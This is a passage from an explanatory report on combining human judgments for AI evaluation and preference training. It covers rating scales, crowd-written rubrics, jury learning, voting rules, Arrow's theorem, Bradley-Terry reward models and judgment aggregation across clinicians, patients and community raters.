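Y wins on the raw ratings and X wins after standardising. The change is right if the clinicians avoid extreme numbers and their one-point preference for X is as strong as a large preference among the patients. But if the clinicians think the three responses are about equally good, standardising inflates a trivial difference. Subtracting the average also assumes that the groups are equally satisfied overall, so if clinicians rate all three responses low because they see a danger in each, standardising removes that warning. Standardised scores can therefore help to rank responses, but they can't show that any of them is good enough to release.

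One person can also mean different things by the same number at different times. Health researchers call this response shift. Brazier and colleagues give the example of an older person who rates their health against what they expect at their age rather than against the best possible health. Economists try to fix the scale with two anchors, full health at 1 and death at 0. In a time trade-off, someone who would accept 8 years in full health in place of 10 years with an illness values life with that illness at 0.8. Even this assumes that people with a long illness can still imagine full health. A rubric designer could have every group rate the same few reference responses, but that works only if the groups see those responses alike. Collecting rankings instead of ratings avoids the problem but introduces other difficulties, which the impossibility theorems for voting describe.

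Groups may also disagree about a rubric's points, and averaging their points requires a common scale too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' weights equally. For a score that adds up weighted criteria, this is the same as averaging the scores from each person's own weights, so the best option is the one with the highest average satisfaction. The result depends on how each person's weights are scaled. Suppose one person puts all the weight on criterion A and another splits it evenly between A and B. If each person's weights must add up to 1, A ends up with 3 times the weight of B. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, as in the transplant study, A gets only 2.4 times as much, because this scaling gives more influence to people who care about several criteria.

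Some people can't put numbers on their priorities. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that infers a range of acceptable weights from their choices between pairs of responses. If a parent prefers a response that meets only B to one that meets only A, then B must carry more than half the weight. In a test with 80 evaluators who made at most four choices each, the method found weights that fit the choices of 78 evaluators. When someone's choices contradict each other, the method drops the weights and ranks one response above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on one.

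### CoVal's crowd-written rubrics

In January 2026, OpenAI tried a way of weighting the public's criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented questions on contested subjects, such as universal basic income. For each question, participants ranked four responses and rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated. Language models helped remove unusable entries, leaving 986 questions and around 15,000 criteria.

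In the full version of the rubrics, each criterion that a response meets contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

and the score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum a response could achieve. If 16 people rate a criterion and their average is 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If a single person rates another criterion at 9, it contributes 9 × 1 = 9. The mean alone would put the single enthusiast ahead by 9 to 5, and adding up the ratings would put the 16 ahead by 80 to 9. The fourth root is a compromise in which doubling a criterion's contribution takes 16 times as many raters.

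The formula has no group weights, so a large group can still outweigh a small one. If three clinicians rate a criterion at 9, it contributes 11.8. If nine community raters then rate it at 3, the mean falls to 4.5 and the contribution to 8.4, although all 12 people want the response to meet the criterion. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, it contributes nothing, just like one that everybody finds irrelevant.

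The core version is a shorter rubric for the same question. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to reword all the criteria as positive, merge duplicates and keep up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full rubric includes both a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while the core rubric includes neither.

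To test the rubrics, the team had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank new responses to 140 of the questions. Each person ranked three responses per question: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite that followed the full rubric and a rewrite for general helpfulness.

| | Full rubric | Core rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per question | 15.4 on average | usually 4 |
| Weights | mean rating × fourth root of raters | equal |
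| Predicts which of two responses a person prefers | a little over 60% | a little over 60% |
| Matches the order of two responses in the crowd's average ranking | 75% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50% on both tests. The rubrics predict the crowd better than they predict an individual, because individual differences partly cancel out in an average ranking. Small gaps between scores barely predicted people's choices, but larger gaps were more reliable. On the four original responses, the full rubric matched the crowd only 61% of the time and the core 58%, but the sets of responses differ too much for a direct comparison.

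Both tests reward agreement with common opinion, so neither can measure how leaving three quarters of the criteria out of the core rubric affects people with unusual views. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. The participants were also not representative of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the same group, all of them could read English and about a third lived in the United States.

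OpenAI compared the participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Its internal reviewers then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility, so a weight in the survey did not amount to a vote on the company's policy.

### Juries with a stated make-up

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the evaluator say openly whose ratings count. The method needs a large set of ratings with some information about each rater, and then works as follows:

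1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would rate a new text.
2. The evaluator fills the seats of a jury by description, for example four clinicians, four patients and four community raters.
3. The software draws many juries at random that fit the description (100 in the study) and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's result.

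The software can also show an evaluator the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result. If jurors graded criterion B in the same proportions as the groups in the fever example, 56% of the 4–4–4 jury would find it met. Moving one seat from the clinicians to the patients would lower this to exactly half, and moving a second would lower it to 44%, so the verdict depends on one or two seats.

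Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional model that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

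They then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, and about 14% of decisions differed from the conventional model's. Some of that change may come from the better predictions, because the comparison changed both the model and the make-up of the jury. The method also doesn't show which jury is right. A developer could pick jurors to get a convenient verdict, so Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected challenge it.

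Later tests give jury learning mixed support. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on five sets of ratings, including lay ratings of how doctors talked to patients with prostate cancer. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, the task its inventors had used to demonstrate it. One possible reason is that only 40% of the toxicity raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other four sets.

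This approach has a serious weakness in predicting the judgments of people who are not in the model's training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from 2,614 people. For raters in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, but identifying the individual rater improved them far more. For new raters, none of this information helped noticeably. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) had also found no significant gain from adding group characteristics to models of individual raters. Being a clinician or a patient may predict health ratings better than age or gender does, but these studies did not test that. Until someone does, predictions for a seat marked "patient" need to be based on ratings from actual patients.

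Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. Xu and colleagues had language models rate the doctors' conversations while playing people from various backgrounds, but adding those ratings to the training data did not improve predictions. They warn that simulation can reduce people to stereotypes, and recommend labelling simulated ratings clearly, using them sparingly and never replacing real people's judgments with them.

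## Voting rules for ranking several responses

Raters don't need to share a scale to rank responses, since a strict rater and a generous one can both put three responses in order. Much of the feedback that developers collect is already in this form, because they often show someone two responses and ask which is better. Combining rankings is a voting problem, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such problems.

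### One panel, several winners

Suppose 11 people rank three responses to the same health question:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clinicians | X | Y | Z |
| 4 patients | Y | Z | X |
| 3 community raters | Z | X | Y |

Majority comparison takes two responses at a time and counts how many raters prefer each. For example, among 11 raters, X beats Y by 7 to 4, Y beats Z by 8 to 3, and Z beats X by 7 to 4. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each rater ranks the responses consistently. Whichever response the panel chooses, at least seven raters prefer a particular one of the others.

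Other rules break the circle in different places:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Count first places | X and Y tie with 4, Z has 3 |
| Borda count | Give a response one point for each response that a rater ranks below it | Y 12, X 11, Z 10 |
| Kemeny's rule | Choose the ranking that agrees with the raters on the most pairs | "X, Y, Z" ties with "Y, Z, X" |
| Maximal lottery | Choose at random, with odds that no alternative can beat on average | X 45%, Y 27%, Z 27% |

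Under Kemeny's rule, the rankings "X, Y, Z" and "Y, Z, X" tie. The 11 raters each order three pairs, and "X, Y, Z" agrees with 7 + 8 + 4 = 19 of these 33 judgments. "Y, Z, X" also agrees with 19, and no other ranking agrees with more than 17. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that under certain assumptions about raters' errors, Kemeny's ranking is also the one most likely to be correct. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that the rule handles incomplete rankings well, which helps when each clinician has time for only a few responses.

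The exact probabilities in the maximal lottery are 5/11 for X and 3/11 each for Y and Z. On average, this lottery ties with always choosing Y, because its 5/11 chance of picking X, which beats Y by 3 votes, offsets its 3/11 chance of picking Z, which loses to Y by 5 votes. It also ties with always choosing X or always choosing Z. If one response beat every other by majority, the lottery would always choose it. Random choice is of little use for ranking models, but it is less strange for a chatbot, which already gives different answers to the same question.

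Y wins under the Borda count only because there is one fewer community rater than there are clinicians or patients. If each group has equal weight, the three responses tie under every rule in the table.

### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count puts Y above X. If Z drops out, X beats Y by 7 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Adding a response can change the ranking just as much. Suppose the panel also ranks Z′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Z that every rater puts directly below it. First place is now worth 3 points, and Z moves from last place to first with 21 points, ahead of Y with 20, X with 15 and Z′ with 10.

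In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule for combining rankings can rule out this kind of dependence. Suppose there are at least three responses and a finite number of raters, and a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking (one without cycles). Suppose the rule also meets two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If every rater prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
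- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each rater orders X and Y.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one rater's every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others think. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the usual conclusion that anyone who combines rankings has to give up some independence. Asking for just a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help, because a similar theorem applies.

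A rating exercise can avoid the theorem's limits in other ways. With only two responses, a simple majority meets every condition. Collecting scores also works if raters use a common scale and keep their scores fixed, because adding Z then doesn't change the gap between X's average and Y's. If a rater lowers Y's score after seeing a better response, the comparison between X and Y again depends on the other responses, so it is safer to show responses one at a time.

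The problem also disappears if everyone agrees on how to order the responses from most to least cautious, and each rater likes a response less the further it is from their own ideal level of caution. Majority preferences then cannot form a cycle. The 11 raters above do not fit this pattern. If they did, nobody would rank the middle of the three responses last, but each response is some group's last choice.

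Near-copies matter because a chatbot can phrase one answer in many ways. Giving 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for fourth partly solves the problem by making the lower places count for less. Y then stays ahead of Z, by 6.75 to 6.33, after the paraphrase is added. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to public rankings of language models. With the adapted rule, adding copies of other models could raise a model by at most 8 places instead of 15, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

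### When raters have a motive to exaggerate

Everything so far assumes that raters are honest. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied voting rules that pick exactly one winner from every possible set of rankings and allow at least three responses to win. They proved that under any such rule, a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, where the same rater always decides the winner.

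In the example, Y wins the Borda count, although the community raters like it least. If two of them falsely rank X above Z, the totals become 13 for X, 12 for Y and 8 for Z, so X, which they prefer to Y, wins. If instead two clinicians try to defeat Y by ranking it last, Z wins with 12 points, and Z is the response clinicians like least. Exaggerating helps only raters who can guess fairly well how others will vote.

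Insincere voting also requires a rater to care about the result. A paid rater with no interest in which model wins has little reason to lie. A specialist who expects lay raters to approve a dangerous response has a stronger reason, as does a developer's employee. In simulations on real votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that a limited number of insincere votes could raise a chosen model's rank considerably. They recommend verified accounts and checks for people whose votes always help the same model.

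Collecting scores does not remove the motive to misreport, since Gibbard's proof covers any kind of ballot as long as the rule involves no chance. The choice of average can still reduce that motive. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating produces a mean of 5, while a rating of 0 lowers the mean to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. The median is 6 either way. Nobody can move a median closer to their true rating by misreporting it, because an exaggerated rating stays on the same side of the median as an honest one.

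That guarantee covers the rating of a single response, and it fails when two responses are compared and the one with the higher median wins. Suppose a rater honestly gives P a 6 and Q a 7, while the other two raters give P a 4 and an 8 and give Q a 3 and a 5. P wins with a median of 6 against Q's 5. If the first rater gives P a 0 instead, P's median drops to 4 and Q wins, which is the result that rater prefers.

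Medians can also hide sincere warnings from a minority of raters, so they suit questions of taste better than questions of safety. If 12 lay raters give a response 8 out of 10 and three clinicians give it a 1 because they have noticed a dangerous error, the median is 8 and the mean is 6.6.

### The vote inside preference training

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score u and assumes that

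probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count when raters differ in ways that the data do not record. They call these differences "hidden context", and the most obvious example is who the rater is.

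Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every response satisfies

observed average win rate = average win rate that the model predicts

If the model predicted too few wins for a response, a higher score would fit the data better. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. The average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale. The proof assumes plenty of data, comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently.

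In the panel of 11, the average win rates are 54.5% for Y, 50% for X and 45.5% for Z, and the fitted scores are 0.12, 0 and −0.12. The fit is poor:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 64% | 47% |
| Y over Z | 73% | 56% |
| Z over X | 64% | 47% |

The model reverses two of the three majority preferences. Adding more raters with the same mix of views would not help, because the majority preferences form a cycle and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

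Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the model still ranks responses by their average value to raters. The ranking can go wrong when one response matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes a response 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 10 points more useful to the other 20%. The response becomes 1.2 points more useful on average, but it loses four out of five comparisons with a response that leaves the information out. The same could happen to a drug warning that matters only in pregnancy.

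They also ran tests on real data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data, without being told which instruction applied, preferred the unsafe response for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses. They then estimated a range of scores for each response and judged it by the low end of the range. In their best version, this reduced the rate of unsafe preferences from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging by the low end gives more influence to raters who object, much like the lowest-group rule.

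Some developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority comparisons they win. In the panel of 11, each of the three responses wins one comparison, so they all tie.

Win rates can also hide the preferences of a large minority. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two groups of users ranking six models. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, users are spread across ten different rankings. Every pairwise result is the same in both groups, so the Bradley-Terry model produces the same list, with a, b and c at the top. That suits the second group, where everyone's favourite is among the three, but in the first group 40% of users like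 those three least. The paper proposes a method that tries to choose the top k models so that no more than about 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all of them. In simulations based on votes from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, the method always met this standard, while the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes failed it for the top four or five. The method needs several comparisons from each user, because single votes cannot show which users agree with each other.

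### Ignoring a unanimous panel

A real reward model cannot give every response its own free score. It has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, using the same weights each time. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied what this does to two basic requirements:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers A to B, A ranks higher.
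- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, that ranking is the result.

They proved that when scores are a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training can break both requirements, as can any other method that minimises a convex penalty. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons at once. If most comparisons depend on how detailed the responses are and only a few on how clear they are, the weights that fit best overall can reverse the order of two responses that every rater ranked the same way.

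This proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the responses that the reward model could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the negative result to more flexible reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training and can handle real data with missing comparisons and cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) addresses the problem in a setting where the distances between alternatives matter.

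### What comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons show which response someone prefers but say little about how much it matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value this can cost:

distortion = highest possible average value / average value of what the rule chooses

The worst case ranges over all possible groups of users. Each user values each response between 0 and 1, and β measures how closely a user's choices follow those values. If β is 5, someone who values one response 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time.

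A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, and the second group chooses against it 62% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. A's average value is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08, but the votes contain no sign of this. With one comparison per user and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

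(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Maximal lotteries achieve this limit. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of that number, or 6.4, and show that its worst case is definitely above 2.5.

In practice, training also keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself. With this constraint, the worst case for ordinary preference training grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the idea of a maximal lottery to the whole chatbot, keeps the better guarantee.

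These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary training comes close to them. The calculation also adds up value across people as if everyone's scale from 0 to 1 meant the same thing, which is the assumption that rankings were supposed to avoid. Its practical lesson is easier to accept, which is that collecting several comparisons from each rater and recording which ones came from the same person is worthwhile. This is because Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is, while one is not enough.

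### The case for choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should therefore choose their voting rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of responses, and a named rule combines the rankings before training starts. At present, one person often judges each set, and the fitting procedure settles any conflicts. They expect a deliberate choice to be fairer, to catch more factual mistakes because people with different backgrounds notice different things, and to win more public support.

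In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three established voting rules produce three different winners. Social choice theory can explain how each rule works, but it can't determine which one a developer should use, and a developer who tries several could keep the most convenient result. Publishing the rule before collecting the rankings would prevent that.

Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless responses to questions that nobody has voted on. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory does not cover this. They add that a chatbot trained with a reward model that has good properties may not have those properties itself. Ge and colleagues limit their argument to cases where raters' values really differ, as opposed to cases where raters are making noisy estimates of one truth. Weighting raters by accuracy is a better fit for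 the second kind of case.

Even if these objections hold, current practice also involves choosing a voting rule. A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to judgments from a mixed group of raters has already chosen a rule close to the Borda count, usually without saying so.

### How far real rankings move

The voting rule often has little effect on real rankings, at least when there are few models or the raters mostly agree. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students rate the responses of 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. The researchers ranked the systems once by adding up the ratings, and again with a method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates how reliable each rater is. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1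 for opposite ones.

Tau was 0.94 with all three ratings for whether a response answered the question, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. Tau was lowest, at 0.69, for the use of general medical knowledge, so about 59 of the 378 pairs changed places. The students also agreed with each other least on that quality (kappa was 0.16, compared with 0.35 on answering the question). The choice of rule seems to matter most where the raters are least consistent, though this comparison covers only three qualities and no patients.

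In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with a method that gives partial credit. A response with an estimated 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7 points instead of 1. They tested both methods on four sets of human ratings, including one on medical summaries, and report that majority voting gave less stable rankings when raters differed in reliability. This is plausible, because removing one rater can reverse a majority of one but changes a probability only slightly. But stability is a limited goal, since a method that consistently ignored patients' ratings could be perfectly stable.

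Leaving models out can also change the order of the rest. Fleisig and colleagues recalculated a ranking of 55 models from more than 100,000 votes, leaving out one developer's models each time. Some of the remaining models moved up to four places relative to each other, partly because there were fewer votes.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of experts and the public, using 10,461 comparisons between six general-purpose models. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. Where both pairs were unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet the two groups ranked the six models identically. With only two people in each group, many comparisons had no majority, so Jha tried five ways of handling splits. Four produced identical expert and crowdworker rankings. Under the fifth, which favoured the first response over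 a tie and a tie over the second response, four of the six models had different positions in the two rankings.

Resampling the comparisons changed at least one model's position 28% of the time, so the rankings were identical partly by luck. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching from experts to crowdworkers would change at least one position 86% of the time, and that with 20 models a change would be almost certain.

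## Combining verdicts across criteria and dividing them between groups

Majority voting can break down even on a single response, when raters judge several things about it and the answers have to add up to one verdict. Suppose a health response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and clear. Five clinicians, five patients and five community raters judge it, and the members of each group agree with each other:

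| Group | Accurate? | Clear? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clinicians | no | yes | no |
| 5 patients | yes | no | no |
| 5 community raters | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority of all 15 | yes (10) | yes (10) | no (10) |

Each rater's verdicts are consistent, but the majority's three verdicts contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. One majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, even though most judges reject one of the two claims and would therefore rule for the defendant.

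The gap can grow with the number of criteria. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who all vote against giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, although a majority of them accepts each of the three premises in its favour. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of finding each of 11 criteria met (the median number in HealthBench), independently of the other criteria and raters. A large panel will almost always pass all 11 by majority vote, but only about 31% of the raters will think that the response meets all of them.

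Scores without cut-offs avoid the problem because researchers get the same average total whether they average the points for each criterion first or add up each rater's points first. The dilemma appears when someone turns opinions into yes-or-no verdicts, which a decision to release a model eventually requires.

### Why no voting rule fixes this

List and Pettit proved a theorem about such verdicts that resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings. Suppose at least two people judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

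- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It treats all raters alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same support get the same verdict.
- The group's verdicts are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows logically from them.

The panel of 15 shows why. Ten raters say "accurate", ten say "clear" and ten say "not acceptable". A rule that treats raters and claims alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the response would then be inaccurate, unclear and yet acceptable.

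Any workable procedure therefore gives up one of the conditions. Majority voting works if the raters can be ordered from left to right so that, on every claim, those who say "yes" are all on one side and those who say "no" are all on the other. Discussion might produce such an order, but this isn't guaranteed. A panel could also let one person decide, or require a larger majority. With three claims, accepting only those with more than two thirds of the vote always gives a consistent result. But in the example each claim has exactly two thirds, so the panel would reach no verdict on any of them.

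Rubrics usually don't treat all claims equally. Raters grade the criteria, and those grades determine the overall result. Training on people's overall preferences instead leaves each person to weigh the qualities privately and report only the conclusion.

### Which vote is right more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, and again in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), compared the two procedures for cases that have a correct answer. Their example is a university department that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. Raters judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right about either quality. Applied to accuracy and clarity, their formulas give these results if half of all responses are accurate and half are clear, independently of each other:

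| Raters | Each rater's accuracy on each criterion | Vote on the criteria is right | Vote on the overall verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 15 | 60% | 81.0% | 77.6% |
| 15 | 80% | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Voting on the criteria is usually better than voting on the overall verdict, except when there are few raters, when they are not very accurate, or when most responses are unacceptable. But the overall vote's advantage in those cases is misleading. In the top row of the table, it scores higher because three quarters of the responses are unacceptable and it rejects most of them. It approves only 30% of the acceptable responses, compared with 42% for a vote on the criteria. Rejecting every response unread would be right 75% of the time, more often than either procedure.

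In this model, voting on the criteria always does better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, extended this result to a broad class of procedures. In their examples, a city council that rightly refuses to build a harbour may not care that it did so for the wrong reason, while a court that reaches the right verdict on bad grounds risks an appeal. Similarly, a developer who only wants to know whether to release a model can ignore the reasons, but one who wants to fix a response needs to know what is wrong with it.

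Overall verdicts can hide a lot of disagreement about reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' and LLM judges' verdicts on whether answers to patients' questions left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge wanted a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

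Voting on the criteria can approve something that most of the group opposes, which Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge is a political drawback. In the example, it accepts the response, and ten of the 15 raters could fairly complain that they had voted against it.

### Giving each group its own criteria

A common proposal is to let clinicians judge whether a response is medically accurate and patients judge whether it is clear and relevant. The response in the example would then fail on both counts.

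Dividing the criteria between groups can improve accuracy a great deal. Suppose, as in the example of accuracy weights, that clinicians are right about medical accuracy 90% of the time and patients are right about clarity 85% of the time, while the other groups do little better than chance on each criterion (55–60%). If three clinicians, three patients and nine community raters vote together on both criteria, and their errors are independent, they get both right about 72% of the time. If the clinicians decide accuracy and the patients decide clarity, this rises to 91%. Unlike accuracy weights, this method doesn't require measuring each rater's accuracy first. These numbers are invented, though. Lay raters do miss harmful errors that clinicians catch, but there is little evidence that a handful of patients can tell what other patients will understand.

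Dividing the criteria between groups also changes whose opinion the final verdict reflects. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, people compared pairs of AI responses overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers predicted that each person would prefer a response that was better on at least one quality and worse on none. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used the person's own scores, and in 28.8% of the same comparisons when it used the average scores of three other raters. Dividing the criteria intentionally replaces some of a person's scores with other people's. That is reasonable when the other group knows a fact that the person doesn't, but harder to defend when the person just finds different things helpful.

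### Who writes which criteria

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five people who had received nutrition advice to write criteria for AI answers about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. Five mathematics teachers and five people who had once had help from a tutor or teaching assistant did the same for answers about algebra. All the participants, and five language models from 2024 or earlier, wrote criteria after seeing only the question, then revised or added to them after reading three answers.

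The experts drew on professional standards. One dietitian, for example, wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared about layout, plain language and practical matters such as cost. The models mostly restated the question. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focus on what information an answer should give and lay users on how the answer should present it.

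Their counts for nutrition are less tidy. These are the average numbers of criteria per person or model, before and after reading the answers:

| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Understandable wording | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
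| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Lay users wrote far more criteria about dietary facts than about wording. Dietitians wrote more about wording than lay users did, but only after seeing the answers. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model-written criterion required an explanation of how it relates to refined grains. The clearest difference is on diet safety, which no lay user mentioned. In mathematics, no lay user wrote a criterion about whether the concepts were correct. These findings support putting experts in charge of safety and correctness, but give little reason to exclude them from judging clarity.

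Szymanski and colleagues propose that each group contribute at a different stage:

1. Experts write detailed criteria from the question alone, so that no particular answer shapes their standards.
2. A language model adds basic checks, also from the question alone, and helps people turn vague wishes into statements that a judge can check.
3. Lay users write criteria while reading answers, as part of the usability tests that developers run anyway.
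4. If the budget allows, experts return to look for errors and omissions in the answers.

Models do not write criteria after seeing the answers, because models that did so in the study tended to describe what the answers contained. A mistake in an answer could then become part of the standard for judging it.

This is a sensible plan for saving experts' time, but nobody has tested it, and the study did not check whether the resulting rubrics give more reliable scores. With five people per group, one talkative dietitian could change the averages. Leaving lay users until the third stage also has a drawback, since they evidently have something to contribute at the start. Before seeing any answers, they asked for a readable layout, which no dietitian did.

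### When the division overrules everyone

Dividing the criteria can produce a result that every rater rejects. Keep the rule that an acceptable response is both accurate and clear, and suppose that three clinicians and three patients judge a new response:

| | Accurate? | Clear? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clinicians | yes | no | no |
| 3 patients | no | yes | no |
| Result of the division | yes (clinicians decide) | yes (patients decide) | yes |

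All six raters think the response is unacceptable, and the procedure accepts it.

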